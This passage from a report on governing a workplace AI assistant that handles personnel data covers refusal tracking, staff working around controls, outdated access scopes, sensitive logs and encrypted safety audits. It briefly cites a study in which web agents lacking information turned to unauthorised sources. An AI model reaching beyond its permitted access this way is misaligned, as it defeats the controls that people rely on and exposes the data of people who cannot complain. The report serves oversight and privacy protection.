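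The firm must also decide how to count drafts that the software refers to a person. One of the models in Yang's test missed 1.4% of harmful actions if referrals counted as catches, and 9.8% if they didn't. The lower figure is fair only if somebody reviews the referrals.

### Signs of trouble in daily use

If the assistant refuses too much, staff rephrase the same question several times, or give up and ask a colleague. The firm can track refusals for each kind of task and regularly ask the assistant some harmless questions from the acceptance test. If managers approve every draft within seconds, they are probably getting too many requests. The AEPD recommends regular audits of whether human supervision works, and the firm could occasionally plant an error in a draft to see who notices.

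**People work around the controls.** If the assistant won't summarise an HR file, an employee may paste the text into the chat or use a private chatbot. Typical signs are long pasted passages, more manual exports from the personnel database, and a fall in the assistant's use while staff are still doing the same work. Agents can do something similar. In *GapLeak* (2026), a study of attacks on web agents, agents that lacked information for a task turned to unauthorised sources. Repeated failed queries to sources outside an agent's scope may be an early sign of this.

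**The scope becomes outdated.** A scope becomes too narrow when the firm renames a field or reorganises a team, and staff then send more requests for individual review. A scope that has become too wide is harder to notice, because the assistant still works. For example, Tom may have left the project that entitled him to its figures, or a team may have shrunk below the minimum group size. The firm can look for fields that the assistant keeps fetching but never uses in an answer, and give every exception an expiry date. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says that organisations should not give agents access to information just because it might be useful in future.

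**The logs become a sensitive store.** A full log contains the rows the assistant fetched, the drafts before redaction and the messages the software blocked. Anyone who can search it for "Maria" may find everything the other controls removed. The firm can search the logs for its planted details to see what they retain, and check who has read them.

The firm can't delete all its logs, because it needs to investigate mistakes and may have to answer to a regulator. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO opened a call for evidence on agents in October 2026 and said that their autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The call's questions cover tamper-evident logs and keeping sessions separate, according to *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026). The AEPD advises recording only what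 traceability and security require, replacing users' names with codes, and setting an expiry date. For Ravi's note, the general log could record that the software removed a health detail at step 6 without storing the detail itself.

Sending logs to an outside company for checking creates another copy of them. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that an auditor needs the user's request, the proposed action and the earlier history, and so receives private material even when it blocks the action. In the paper's alternative, the firm converts this material into encrypted numbers, which the auditor can compare with examples of unsafe actions but can't decrypt. Each comparison took about 0.18 seconds in a typical configuration, and encryption didn't change any of the decisions measured. The method was tested on unsafe tool calls, so a firm would need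 suitable examples of oversharing to use it for that purpose.

The people in the records may never learn that something went wrong, since many of them don't use the assistant. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) raises this concern about people who write to somebody whose agent reads the mailbox. The statement is mainly about training AI models, but the same lack of awareness affects complaints. Ravi has no reason to report a stray remark about Maria's health, and Maria can't complain about an email she has never seen. The firm can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that the controls work, so it should regularly check a random sample of sent messages.
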